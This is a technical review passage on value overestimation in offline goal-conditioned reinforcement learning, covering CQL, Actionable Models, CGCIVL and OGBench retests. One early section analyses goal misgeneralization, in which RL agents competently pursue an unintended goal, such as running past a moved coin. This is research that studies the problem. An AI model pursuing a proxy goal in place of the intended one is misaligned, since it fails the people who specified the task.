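A map of values also does not reliably predict an agent's behavior. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay beside the wall at the end of the level. The learned value was highest just in front of that wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 cases and kept moving away from the point with the highest value. That agent learned by playing, but GCIVL also trains its policy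 separately from its values, so its behavior could diverge from them too.

Success rate, the standard score on OGBench, measures behavior directly, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that got stuck at a local maximum of the learned value function from one that took the wrong corridor or fell over.

As with the button puzzles, success rates on reachable goals can't show how often an agent pursues an unreachable one. Adding unreachable goals to the test would not help, because every agent would score zero on them, whether it stood still or spent the whole trial pushing against a wall. Researchers would have to record where the agent went, or count how often it chose an unreachable target when a reachable one was available.

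### Is this goal misgeneralization?

When a robot receives one goal and drives somewhere else, its failure resembles what AI safety researchers call goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues define this as an agent keeping its capabilities in a new situation but pursuing the wrong goal. When they moved the coin in their video game to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, skillfully avoiding obstacles. They separately counted episodes in which the agent died or got stuck as failures of capability.

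They also proposed a formal test of whether a path looks more like the work of an agent pursuing some goal or of a device following fixed rules. In a small grid world, any accessible square could be the goal. When an agent went to the goal's old location after the goal had moved, the test gave a 99.99 percent probability that it was pursuing a goal. For an agent that got stuck, the probability was 7 percent.

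*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) adds the condition that the system must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. One of the paper's agents had learned to visit colored spheres by following an expert. When the researchers paired it with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following the partner and collected penalties, which they count as goal misgeneralization. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, but they don't count this failure as goal misgeneralization.

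By either definition, most of the evidence on inflated values points to failures of capability. The point mass in the corner is stuck, and HIQL chooses its subgoals using values that rank states in the wrong order. The oracle experiment shows that HIQL can still walk, but the oracle supplied the route, and finding the route is part of the task. Ahn and colleagues do not report that the failing agents consistently headed for some other place.

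A single path may not be enough to tell whether a robot that drives to a corner and stays there is stuck or is treating the corner as its goal. Starting it from many different places would help. If it took an efficient route to the same corner each time, the corner would be a plausible goal. If it stopped in a different place each time, it would more likely be getting caught at the nearest local peak in its learned values.

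*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent with a more accurate model of its environment should make fewer incompetent mistakes, but may pursue a wrong goal more effectively. Bagatella and Martius found that planning ahead usually raised success rates without any change to the values. This suggests that many of their agents had been stuck at local maxima in the value estimates rather than pursuing a coherent wrong goal. In the maze and the button room, planning alone left large errors uncorrected, so the result is weaker evidence about failures there.

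The definitions of goal misgeneralization fit unreachable goals poorly. Shah and colleagues' condition excludes a robot that keeps driving at the wall below a ledge it can't climb, because the robot lacks the ability to reach the ledge. Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only goal-directed behavior and a low reward, and every policy gets a low reward when the goal is unreachable.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relates such errors to two kinds of failure in agents that propose intermediate targets and then evaluate them. Judging whether a target is feasible requires knowing what the agent can do, so a wrong judgment is a failure of capability. The error also makes the agent more likely to adopt a bad target, which is closer to goal misgeneralization.

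An agent can misgeneralize its goal even when the goal is given as an input. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger studied a simple environment where the user could specify some goals explicitly but not others. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, often for no clear reason. They suggest that subtle features of the environment influence which goals an agent pursues. This mechanism differs from an inflated value for the requested goal.

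Among the value errors, leakage through walls is the best candidate for goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) attributes goal misgeneralization to a proxy goal, which leads to behavior similar to the intended goal's in training but not in new situations. Straight-line distance could be such a proxy, since it matches the length of the route in open space but not behind a wall. If a robot reliably navigated to the point nearest the goal on the wrong side of a wall and stayed there, it would be competently pursuing the wrong target. The value maps by Kang and colleagues have the shape that would produce this behavior, but they don't show the paths that agents took.

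## Is caution about unseen actions enough?

Most protections against inflated values in offline reinforcement learning come from work on agents with a single task. For such an agent, the main danger is an action that the recordings don't contain. Suppose every recorded drive goes forward or turns left at some point in a hallway. The network still outputs a value for turning right. If that value is too high, nothing in the data corrects it, so the policy learns to turn right and the Bellman update passes the error back to earlier states.

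Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trace value overestimation to a mismatch in training. The Bellman target uses the value of an action the learned policy would choose, but training fits values only for actions in the data.

### Three protections

Conservative Q-Learning, or CQL, lowers the values of unseen actions directly. It adds a penalty to the usual squared error between Q and its Bellman target. In its best-known form, the penalty at a state s is

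α · ( log Σₐ exp Q(s,a) − average of Q(s,a) over the recorded actions ).

The first term in the brackets is a soft maximum, which is close to the highest value of any action at that state. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. If driving forward is the only recorded action and has a value of −10, while turning right has a guessed value of −3, the expression in the brackets is about 7. Training can shrink it by lowering the value of the right turn. Once that value reaches −15, the expression is below 0.01 and the penalty has almost no further effect.

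Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough α, penalties of this kind keep the estimated average value of the policy's actions at or below the true average. The guarantee doesn't cover each action separately, and the values of some recorded actions can still be too high because the second term in the bracket pushes them up. On many benchmark tasks, CQL achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

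Another protection is to learn only from recorded actions. In the simplest version, the Bellman target uses the next recorded action instead of the best action. This gives the value of the recorded behavior, which may be poor. Kostrikov and colleagues showed that such methods do very badly on ant mazes that require stitching. Their implicit Q-learning (IQL), from which GCIQL and GCIVL derive, instead uses the expectile loss to favor the best recorded actions.

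The remaining approach leaves the values alone and keeps the policy close to the data. One common objective, which Park, Oberai and colleagues (2025), in *Transitive RL*, write out for goals, maximizes

Q(s,aπ,g) + α log π(a|s,g),

where aπ is an action from the policy and a is the recorded one. The second term rewards the policy for giving the recorded action a high probability. The weighted imitation that GCIVL uses has a similar effect, since the policy only ever copies recorded actions.

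Recent work combines these protections in different ways. According to Zhou and colleagues, standard goal-conditioned methods either keep the policy close to the data while learning values or learn values only from recorded actions, and then extract the policy with some form of imitation. *SutureFormer* (2026), which learns surgical trajectories in image pixels from expert recordings, combines the CQL penalty with imitation.

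In robotics, the penalty is often temporary. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) applies it while a robot learns from 40 human-operated demonstrations, then drops it when the robot starts to practice. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the penalty for unseen actions that move a robot's hand towards a reference path, because useful actions can be absent from the demonstrations.

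All these protections tie the agent to what the dataset contains. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such agents struggle wherever the recorded transitions are low-quality.

### Actionable Models

Chebotar and colleagues adapted this caution to goals in *Actionable Models*, where Q estimates the probability of reaching a goal. They created their artificial failures from unseen actions. For each recorded transition and goal, the loss is

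(Q(s,a,g) − y)² + average of (Q(s,ã,g) − 0)² over sampled unseen actions ã.

The target y is 1 if the next state is the goal. Otherwise it is γ times the estimated value at the next state. The first part of the loss fits the recorded action's estimated value to y, and the second pushes the estimated values of unseen actions towards 0, the value of certain failure.

To find unseen actions, the algorithm draws candidates uniformly from all possible actions and discards any that are too close to the recorded one. It then selects from the rest with probability proportional to exp(Q), so it corrects high-value actions more often. The preference is mild because values lie between 0 and 1, which makes any action at most about 2.7 times as likely to be selected as another.

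A target of 0 implies that an agent never recovers from an unseen action. Chebotar and colleagues acknowledge that it sometimes would. An office robot could swerve around a chair in a way no recording shows and still reach the kitchen. But the data don't show which deviations are harmless, so the method treats them all as failures unless a recording demonstrates the recovery. This rarely hurts if the recorded action is good, since the robot would choose it anyway. But if the recordings show a long detour, the method pushes the value of an unrecorded shortcut towards 0.

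The method described so far covers only goals within a single recording. To combine recordings, Chebotar and colleagues added goal chaining, which cuts a recording at some state sᵢ and pairs it with a random goal g from the dataset. The reward for the final step is the current estimate Q(sᵢ,aᵢ,g). If another recording passes through a similar point and reaches g, that estimate rises towards 1, and training passes the higher value back through the first recording.

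If no recording leads on to g, the estimate should fall to 0. Chebotar and colleagues expect the artificial failures to achieve this, because those failures also apply to random goals. But the failures directly lower only the values of unseen actions, and the reward here is the value of a recorded action. At the last step of a full recording, that value is its own training target, so the error is zero whatever the value is. The value can fall only if the network generalizes from the unseen actions around it.

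### The robot experiments

The real-robot data came from an unrelated project in which seven robot arms had practiced 12 tasks, mostly with food objects. It contained more than 800,000 episodes, or over six months of continuous operation. The policies that produced it ranged from random to nearly optimal, and none took goals as input.

For each test, the researchers photographed the desired arrangement, moved the objects away and gave the robot the photograph as its goal. Hindsight Q-learning without artificial failures succeeded in 0 percent of attempts at grasping a particular object, rearranging objects and placing an object in a container. The full method succeeded in 66 percent of attempts at container placing, the hardest of the three tasks. Without goal chaining, the success rate fell to 8 percent. Chebotar and colleagues attribute the drop to the length of the task, since grasping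 and placing are more likely to occur in separate episodes.

To isolate this effect in simulation, they cut recordings of a similar task into a grasping part and a placing part, then shuffled the parts. Success again dropped considerably without chaining. Values for goals from other recordings are therefore useful, even though they are the least certain.

The simulated experiments also tested a variant that created its failure examples by pairing recorded actions, rather than unseen ones, with random goals and a reward of 0. It learned only block pick-and-place, the easiest of the four tasks, and did worse on it than plain imitation. Hindsight Q-learning without failure examples learned none of the four tasks.

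Chebotar and colleagues explain that in a large dataset, a random goal may come from a different scene. If the robot is reaching for a banana and the goal image shows another table, the network can output 0 without learning how to grasp. It learns to recognize unrelated goals, but it still needs to learn which actions are good or bad for the same goal. An agent that practices gets more useful failures, because it sometimes narrowly misses a goal it was trying to reach.

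These results show that some caution about actions is necessary in this setting, but not that it is sufficient. The researchers photographed every test goal in the same scene, so they never tested the robot on an arrangement it couldn't produce.

### A recorded action can still get the wrong value

Kumar and colleagues note that training never needs a value at an unfamiliar state, because every next state in a Bellman target comes from the dataset. They therefore apply CQL's penalty to unseen actions at recorded states. Goals undermine this premise, because a recorded state and a recorded goal can still form an unfamiliar pair.

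*GTRL* contains a clear example. For a random goal g, its training target is usually γQ̄(s′,a′,g), where s′ is the recorded next state, a′ is the action recorded there and g is itself a recorded state. The target contains no unseen action, state or goal. But the recording shows only where a′ led, so the value is a guess unless other transitions show whether the agent could go on to reach g.

The dead-end example by Ke and colleagues shows why none of the three protections removes such an error. Suppose the move from s1 to the dead end s3 and the correct move from s1 to s2 are equally common in the data. The value of s3 is stuck at 0, so the move to s3 has an estimated value of −1, while the correct move has an estimated value of −2.

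Learning only from recorded actions changes nothing, because the recordings contain both moves.

Keeping the policy close to the data doesn't help either. Weighted imitation with a scaling constant of 1 weights the move to s3 about 2.7 times as heavily as the move to s2, so the policy goes to the dead end 73 percent of the time. Plain imitation, which ignores the values, would go there only half the time.

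CQL weakens the error without reversing it. Let d be the estimated value of the move to s3 minus that of the move to s2. Setting the derivative of the CQL loss to zero at s1 gives

d = 1 − 2α · tanh(d/2).

Without a penalty, d is 1. With α = 1 it is about 0.5, and with α = 10 it is about 0.09. It never reaches zero, because d = 0 would make the right-hand side 1, so the wrong move keeps the higher value however strong the penalty is. If one move were more common in the data, a strong enough penalty would favor that move, whether or not it led to the goal. The penalty also can't correct the stuck value at s3, because no recorded action starts there.

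The same thing can happen in trained networks. Kang and colleagues found high values spreading through maze walls in GCIVL. Unseen actions can't explain this, because GCIVL's value loss contains no actions. Zemtsov and colleagues also warn that methods like GCIQL and GCIVL can overestimate the values of unconnected state-goal pairs, which they attribute to the optimism of the expectile loss.

Caution about unseen actions is not enough when the goal is also unseen. It prevents a network from overestimating actions that are missing from the data, but the value of a recorded action depends on the state it leads to, and the network may overestimate that state's value for a new goal.

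### From values to behavior

Even good value estimates don't guarantee a good policy. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that offline agents are often limited less by their value estimates than by how they turn those estimates into a policy and how well that policy generalizes to new situations.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that a policy network trained only on recorded actions can still produce actions that the data doesn't support. If half the recorded paths pass a pillar on the left and half on the right, a simple network may average the two and drive into the pillar.

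In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of drift on a task where an ant dribbles a ball. They trained one policy by plain imitation and marked out a region meant to contain 95 percent of its actions. After training, 6.8 percent of that policy's actions fell outside the region, compared with 16.8 percent for a policy that maximized Q while imitating the data and 31.3 percent for one that weighted its imitation by value. Actions outside the region tended to have higher estimated values.

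That pattern is consistent with a policy that favors actions with overestimated values, but it doesn't prove this, because the researchers drew the region in a two-dimensional projection of the actions, and weighted imitation is supposed to favor rare actions when they are good.

Lin and colleagues also varied the strength, α, of a goal-conditioned CQL penalty on a task with two cubes. The policy stayed closest to the data at α = 2, but its success rate was highest at α = 10. With still stronger penalties, success fell and the policy moved no closer to the data. Lin and colleagues suggest that a very strong penalty squeezes all the values together, so they no longer separate good actions from mediocre ones. The formula for d shows how this could happen, since the penalty would shrink correct and incorrect gaps between two equally common moves in the same way.

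Their alternative is to train the policy by imitation alone, without using values. At each step, the policy proposes several actions, and the agent takes the one with the highest Q-value. This raised the average success rate with IQL's values from 48 to 68 percent over 30 goals in six OGBench environments. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because Lin and colleagues chose the number of proposals separately for each test goal. But on the 4×4 button puzzle, any number from 4 to 32 at least doubled the original IQL policy's 32 percent success rate.

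The table gives success rates in percent with IQL's values.

| Proposed actions per step | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 5 | 69 | 77 | 69 | 69 | 62 |
| 4×4 button puzzle | 0 | 32 | 64 | 76 | 78 | 76 |

With one proposal, the values don't affect which action the agent takes. Picking at random from 32 proposals on the cube task was no better than using one, so the improvement comes from using the values to choose. The decline with larger numbers of proposals suggests that some values are still too high. Lin and colleagues argue that a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual action with an inflated value, which the agent then selects. A smaller sample reduces this risk but may omit the best action, and no sample can include an action that the imitating policy never proposes.

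How a method's values rank goals is also a poor guide to its behavior. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained policies from four kinds of values with the same weighted imitation. They tested whether a recorded action scored higher for a goal that its trajectory later reached than for a random goal. On a robot-arm task called Scene, the quasimetric method QRL passed this test more reliably than GCIQL, but its best success rate was 22 percent, against 87 percent for GCIQL. The test varies only the goal, so it doesn't measure how well the values rank actions for a given goal, which is what a policy needs. Random goals failed as negative examples in *Actionable Models* for much the same reason.

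Results can also depend heavily on tuning. Töpperwien and colleagues tried 64 combinations of the learning rate and the scaling constant for imitation. On the medium ant maze, only 3 percent of the combinations got GCIVL within a tenth of its own best success rate, compared with 59 percent for QRL. A low score for one configuration may therefore be weak evidence about the learned values.

In the large ant maze, the experiments by Lin and colleagues come close to separating errors about actions from errors about goals. Every proposed action came from a policy that only imitated the data, so most of the actions should have been well supported. For three of the five test goals, IQL's values gave the best results with only one proposal, so using the values to choose among plausible actions did no better than ignoring them. Either inflated values for poorly connected state-goal pairs or the noise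 that makes distant goals hard to rank could explain this.

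## What happens when the values of unseen goals are pushed down?

Being cautious about actions does not change the values of unfamiliar goals, so Ke and colleagues lower those values directly. Their method, conservative goal-conditioned implicit value learning (CGCIVL), adds a penalty on the values of random goals to GCIVL. An experiment with unpenalized GCIVL motivated the design.

### Mixing in random goals

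Ke and colleagues trained GCIVL on the large point maze with λ = 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, where λ (α in the paper) is the share of training goals that come from later in the same trajectory. The other goals were random states from the dataset.

On the navigate data, whose long recordings contain routes like those in the test, GCIVL did best at λ = 1, and its success fell as random goals were mixed in. On the stitch data, GCIVL failed at every setting.

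Only random goals give the network the cross-trajectory pairs that the stitch tests need, but they also introduce unconnected pairs. Ke and colleagues conclude that the inflated values of these unconnected pairs mislead the policy.

Success on the navigate data could also fall because fewer training examples have a complete recorded route, even if no value were too high. With a fixed number of training steps, each random goal replaces one whose route is in the data, so lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 halves the number of such examples.

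### A penalty on random goals

CGCIVL minimizes

GCIVL loss + η · average of V(s,g) over random states s and random goals g.

The extra term pushes values down with a strength set by the constant η. It does for unseen goals what CQL's penalty does for unseen actions. It pushes equally hard on every random pair, but the ordinary loss pushes back harder on some pairs than on others.

Suppose each pair had its own entry in a table. Let T be the ordinary training target for a pair, p_rand(g) the chance of drawing g at random from the dataset, and p_mix(g|s) the chance of drawing it from the training mixture. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, up to a constant factor in η,

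V(s,g) = T − η · p_rand(g) / p_mix(g|s).

The fraction is small for pairs that appear often in training. For example, if a navigate dataset has a million states and one state has 500 later states in its trajectory, relabeling is 2,000 times as likely as a random draw to pick a given one of those 500 as the goal. With λ = 0.5, each update subtracts about η/1,000 from the value of each of those goals, but 2η from the value of a goal that never follows the state in any trajectory.

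Bootstrapping then adds up these deductions along the route, discounting the later ones. For an unreachable goal the deductions never stop, so they total 2η/(1 − γ). This is 2 points at γ = 0.99 and η = 0.01, the setting Ke and colleagues used.

Two points is little compared with errors of 50 points or more. But the formula applies only where a training target opposes the penalty. In the three-state example from earlier, no recorded move leaves the dead end s3, so nothing opposes the penalty there and its value keeps falling. Once it is below −1, the agent at s1 makes the correct move. (This works only if the random states in the penalty include the last states of trajectories.)

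### Why connected pairs fall too

The size of the deduction depends on whether a single recording leads from s to g, and the loss doesn't account for routes that join several recordings. In the corridor maze, the robot can get from A to E by joining two recordings but can't get from A to the ledge L, yet each update deducts 2η from the values of both goals.

The total is about 0.04 points for E and 2 points for L. On the way to E, the large deductions stop at C because a single recording leads from there to E.

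This difference almost disappears for distant goals. If a goal is 500 steps away and a single recording covers only the last 100, the total deduction is 1.96 points, compared with 2 for an unreachable goal. The true values of the two goals differ by only 0.7 points, so in this calculation the penalty barely helps separate them.

CGCIVL therefore needs something else to hold up the values of connected pairs, and it uses the triangle inequality. For a chain of intermediate states w₁, …, wₙ,

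V(s,g) ≥ V(s,w₁) + V(w₁,w₂) + … + V(wₙ,g).

Each segment can lie within a single recording, where the deductions are tiny. In the corridor, V(A,C) and V(C,E) are both −1.99, so a network that obeys the inequality can't lower V(A,E) below −3.98, which is close to the correct value of −3.94. The pair (A,L) has no such lower bound, because every chain from A to L contains at least one unconnected segment.

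Discounting weakens this floor as distances grow. At γ = 0.995, a 200-step segment has a value of −126.6, so two such segments add up to −253. This is below −200, the value of an unreachable goal, so the inequality would allow the network to assign −200 to a goal at the end of the combined 400-step route, where the true value is −173. The network may do better in practice because it has to fit many short distances at once, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

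Because of the inequality, the penalty can also lower the values of pairs that should keep theirs. If training pushes V(A,E) below −3.98, then V(A,C) or V(C,E) must fall too. Only the ordinary loss on those two pairs counteracts this drop, which limits how large η can usefully be.

### Two networks

A perfect value function obeys the triangle inequality, but a partly trained one need not. Bootstrapping might already have produced good values for two segments while the value of the whole route is still far too low. Ke and colleagues warn that forcing the inequality on such intermediate values can harm learning, so they divide the work between two networks:

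- The unrestricted network learns by bootstrapping with the usual GCIVL loss. An additional squared-error term pulls its values for random goals towards those of the quasimetric network.
- The quasimetric network can only output values that obey the triangle inequality. It learns to copy the unrestricted network's values, and the penalty applies here.

The lowered values return to the unrestricted network, which uses them in its next training targets. About 80 percent of the goals for the copying step come from later in the same trajectory, so the quasimetric network fits pairs from the same trajectory most closely.

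CGCIVL then extracts a two-level policy as HIQL does, using the values of the unrestricted network. The second value network adds little to the running time. In a comparison by Bae and colleagues, CGCIVL took 4,927 seconds and HIQL 4,686.

### What the guarantees require

Ke and colleagues prove four main results about the penalized values:

- If η is large enough to outweigh sampling error, then with high probability no learned value is higher than the true value for the policy under evaluation.
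- If η is small enough, the values of in-trajectory pairs are too low by no more than a chosen tolerance. It is sufficient for η to be at most the tolerance times (1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of one point allows an η of up to 0.01.
- For any η above zero, the values of cross-trajectory pairs are lower than those of in-trajectory pairs by any chosen margin, provided that λ is close enough to 1.
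- If the values also form a quasimetric, the same is true of unconnected pairs compared with all connected pairs, again for λ close enough to 1.

The conditions on η pull in opposite directions. With little data, the sampling error may be so large that no single η satisfies both.

The condition on λ comes from the deduction for cross-trajectory pairs, which is η/(1 − λ) per update, or 2η at λ = 0.5, 10η at λ = 0.9 and 100η at λ = 0.99. The deduction grows with λ because the ordinary loss then contains fewer random goals and counteracts the penalty on them less.

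But Ke and colleagues set λ to 0.9 for the navigate data and 0.5 for the stitch data, where lowering λ considerably improved CGCIVL's success in their experiments. The setting that works best for joining recordings is therefore far from the one for which the theory predicts a clear separation.

The separation of cross-trajectory from in-trajectory pairs would also be undesirable on its own, because it would rank a goal two steps away in another recording below a goal 500 steps away in the same one. The result about connected pairs is meant to fix this, but its proof has a gap. The proof takes the low values of unconnected pairs from the table formula, which lets every value change independently, while a quasimetric network ties the values together. The definition of a connected pair also requires recordings to share exact states, which the ant's recordings almost never do.

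### Results on OGBench

The table gives average success rates in percent from the experiments by Ke and colleagues, over eight training runs and five test goals.

| Dataset | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | HIQL | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, large maze, stitch | 12 | 31 | 84 | 13 | 98 |
| Point mass, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 81 |
| Ant, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 36 |
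| Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 34 |
| One cube | 53 | 68 | 5 | 15 | 84 |
| Scene | 42 | 51 | 5 | 38 | 77 |
| 3×3 button puzzle | 6 | 95 | 1 | 12 | 13 |

CGCIVL had the highest average, or tied for it, on 16 of the 18 maze datasets. It trailed another method by the most on the 3×3 puzzle, where it succeeded in 13 percent of attempts and GCIQL in 95 percent. The penalty probably didn't cause this gap, because GCIVL and HIQL have no penalty and did no better. GCIQL's advantage more likely comes from its Q function or how it extracts a policy. On the 4×4 puzzle, CGCIVL did slightly better than GCIQL, succeeding in 32 percent of attempts compared with 26 percent.

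Ke and colleagues report a HIQL score of 25 percent for the ant in the giant maze, compared with 2 percent in OGBench's results. They trained for two million steps on that dataset and three million on the two giant humanoid datasets, instead of the usual one million. Their HIQL scores are higher than OGBench's on those three datasets and identical on the other maze datasets, so they probably trained HIQL for longer too, which would make the comparison fair. If so, longer training raised HIQL's success with the ant by 23 points, and switching to CGCIVL added only 11 more.

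### How much does the penalty contribute?

CGCIVL differs from GCIVL in its penalty, quasimetric network and two-level policy. Ke and colleagues tested each of these on point mazes.

Without the penalty (η = 0), the method performed poorly on both the navigate and the stitch data for the giant maze. Success also fell when η was too large. Removing the quasimetric network severely reduced success, especially on the stitch data. Removing the upper policy lowered success on long tasks but made little difference on easier ones.

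The test with η = 0 is the best evidence that the penalty helps, since nothing else in the method changed. It suggests that a quasimetric network and a two-level policy aren't enough in this maze without the penalty. The penalty isn't enough on its own either, since the method did much worse without the quasimetric network.

The effect of random goals also changed. GCIVL failed on the large stitch data regardless of λ, while CGCIVL improved as λ fell. CGCIVL evidently makes the cross-trajectory pairs useful, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the other two changes.

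Maps of the learned values in the giant point maze suggest that much of the improvement comes from the quasimetric network. Far from the goal, where GCIVL's values were nearly uniform and too low, CGCIVL's were more accurate. A penalty alone would have lowered the values further, but the triangle inequality can raise them.

QRL also suggests that structure matters, since it scores 50 percent on the giant stitch data with a quasimetric network and no two-level policy. However, its training objective also pushes random pairs apart while keeping recorded neighbors close, which resembles CGCIVL's penalty, so QRL doesn't show the effect of structure without a penalty.

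None of these experiments compares the learned values of connected and unconnected pairs, although the theory is about the gap between them. In a small maze with known routes, researchers could measure that gap directly while changing only η.

### Retests

Kang and colleagues found two features of CGCIVL's official code that affect its scores. On some tasks, the code uses the agent's x–y coordinates as the subgoal, so the method doesn't have to learn a subgoal representation. On others, it uses a single policy instead of the two-level one. Using the coordinates greatly improves scores on the point-mass tasks, and using a single policy improves scores on the cube tasks.

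They reran CGCIVL with the same hyperparameters but used learned subgoals and a two-level policy on every task. The table compares the new results with the original ones and with HIQL's, averaged over the datasets for each environment.

| Environment | Datasets | HIQL | CGCIVL, original | CGCIVL, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point maze | 6 | 45 | 88 | 68 |
| Ant maze | 6 | 69 | 78 | 71 |
| Humanoid maze | 6 | 45 | 56 | 45 |
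| Cubes | 3 | 8 | 45 | 12 |
| Scene | 1 | 38 | 77 | 56 |

HIQL also uses learned subgoals and two policy levels, so comparing it with the rerun comes closer to isolating the changes to the value function. Together, the penalty and the quasimetric network are associated with a gain of 23 points in the point mazes, but only 2 with the ant and none with the humanoid. The gain of 18 points on Scene is uncertain because the rerun's scores there had a standard deviation of 16 points.

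On the giant stitch datasets, success in the rerun fell from 81 to 47 percent for the point mass, from 36 to 8 percent for the ant, and from 34 to 15 percent for the humanoid. Shorter training might explain part of the drop for the ant and the humanoid. Kang and colleagues trained their own method for one million steps, and if they did the same with CGCIVL, it had only a half or a third of its original training on those datasets. CGCIVL was originally trained for one million steps on the point mass, so training time is less likely to explain that drop.

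The small gain with the ant and the humanoid could mean that the penalty has little effect there, or that the quasimetric network lowers success about as much as the penalty raises it. In other experiments, Kang and colleagues used a quasimetric network in plain GCIVL, without a penalty that lowers values. Success rose in the mazes but tended to fall in robot manipulation.

A quasimetric network combined with a two-level policy, with no penalty or other extra term in the value loss, reached 25 percent on the giant stitch data for the point mass, 34 percent for the ant and 44 percent for the humanoid. The rerun of CGCIVL did better with the point mass, at 47 percent, but worse with the ant, at 8 percent, and the humanoid, at 15 percent.

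That comparison isn't a clean test of the penalty either, because the unpenalized version also used different settings, including a discount factor of 0.999, and the ant's results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 points. But the results show that a method can score well above HIQL's 2 percent with the ant and 3 percent with the humanoid without pushing down the values of random goals.

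Extra constraints on the values may help most in the point maze. Its state has only two coordinates, and Kang and colleagues note that this, combined with long routes, makes both values and policies prone to overfitting. All three tests in which Ke and colleagues removed or varied parts of CGCIVL used the point maze, so their results may overstate how much the penalty matters for other agents.

The October 2026 comparison by Bae and colleagues reuses the original CGCIVL scores for the large and giant mazes with navigate and stitch data, so it doesn't independently confirm them. It adds new runs on other datasets, including "explore" data, which consist of noisy, unstructured wandering, and a version of the ant maze in which the agent sees only images.

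| Dataset | HIQL | CGCIVL |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, teleporter maze, navigate | 42 | 29 |
| Ant, teleporter maze, stitch | 36 | 36 |
| Ant, teleporter maze, explore | 34 | 53 |
| Point mass, teleporter maze, navigate | 18 | 28 |
| Point mass, teleporter maze, stitch | 34 | 37 |
| Ant, large maze, explore | 4 | 6 |
| Ant with images, medium maze, stitch | 87 | 30 |
| Ant with images, medium maze, explore | 0 | 38 |
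| Ant with images, large maze, navigate | 53 | 37 |
| Ant with images, large maze, stitch | 28 | 7 |

In the teleporter mazes, CGCIVL averages 37 percent and HIQL 33. A large improvement would be surprising, because CGCIVL keeps the expectile loss, which overestimates values when some outcomes are lucky. A lucky trip through a teleporter in the data gives an in-trajectory pair, whose value the penalty barely lowers. The results also varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points for the point mass on the stitch data.

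With images, CGCIVL did much worse than HIQL on the stitch data for the medium and large mazes, although Ke and colleagues designed it for that kind of data. In the giant maze with images, CGCIVL scored 2 percent and HIQL zero. CGCIVL's clearest gains were on explore data, in the teleporter maze and the medium maze with images. In the large ant maze with explore data, CGCIVL and HIQL almost always failed, while the two methods that plan over a graph of recorded states scored 94 and 97 percent.

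## How many reachable goals does pessimism give up?

Lowering the values of unseen goals can keep an agent from heading for unreachable places, but also for reachable ones. In the corridor maze, the alcove F appears in none of the three recordings, and the recordings would be the same if a wall closed it off from cell D. No method can therefore get V(C,F) right both with and without the wall from the recordings alone. A penalty that lowers V(C,F) to −100 is right if there is a wall and 98 points too low if there isn't.

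When pessimism makes an agent avoid a reachable goal, the agent loses nothing if it would have failed to reach that goal anyway.

*What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) is the first systematic study of this question. It concludes that pessimism hinders agents from reaching unseen goals, but its results suggest that the harm is usually modest and that some pessimism often helps.

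### A point agent and a half-circle

The simplest test uses a point that moves across an open plane, by up to one unit per step along each axis. Nothing blocks the point, so it can reach every goal by moving towards it. The recordings and their goals lie mainly on the upper half of a circle of radius 10. The test goals lie all the way around that circle and around a larger one of radius 20. About half the goals on the smaller circle are therefore familiar, while those on the larger circle are off-support.

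Yang and colleagues compared several methods, including:

- Plain imitation, which copies the recorded action for the recorded goal.
- WGCSL, which imitates relabeled recordings and gives more weight to actions that its learned values rate highly.
- DDPG+HER, which uses relabeled data to train a policy that picks the action with the highest Q-value. It has no protection against inflated values for unseen actions.
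- CQL+HER, which is DDPG+HER with the CQL penalty on unseen actions.

The table gives success rates in percent.

| Recordings | Circle | Plain imitation | WGCSL | CQL+HER | DDPG+HER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | smaller | 67 | 82 | 39 | 0 |
| 10 clean | larger | 45 | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 noisy | smaller | 29 | 94 | 52 | 0 |
| 10 noisy | larger | 6 | 53 | 16 | 0 |
| 50 noisy | smaller | 57 | 96 | 84 | 60 |
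| 50 noisy | larger | 10 | 81 | 75 | 16 |

With 10 clean recordings, CQL+HER stayed in the upper half of the plane and reached only 39 percent of the goals on the smaller circle, so it must have missed some familiar goals too. DDPG+HER overestimated unseen actions and followed odd paths that reached no goals. Plain imitation did well with clean recordings but copied the errors in noisy ones.

Yang and colleagues also varied α, the strength of the CQL penalty. The next table gives success rates on the larger circle. With α = 0, the method is DDPG+HER.

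| Recordings | α = 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 noisy | 0 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 19 | 7 |
| 50 noisy | 16 | 46 | 66 | 75 | 52 | 21 |

With 50 noisy recordings, a moderate penalty raised success on off-support goals from 16 to 75 percent, but a strong one lowered it to 21 percent. With 10 clean recordings, success never exceeded 9 percent at any penalty setting. Too much pessimism can't fully explain that failure, because the agent did no better with a weak penalty or none.

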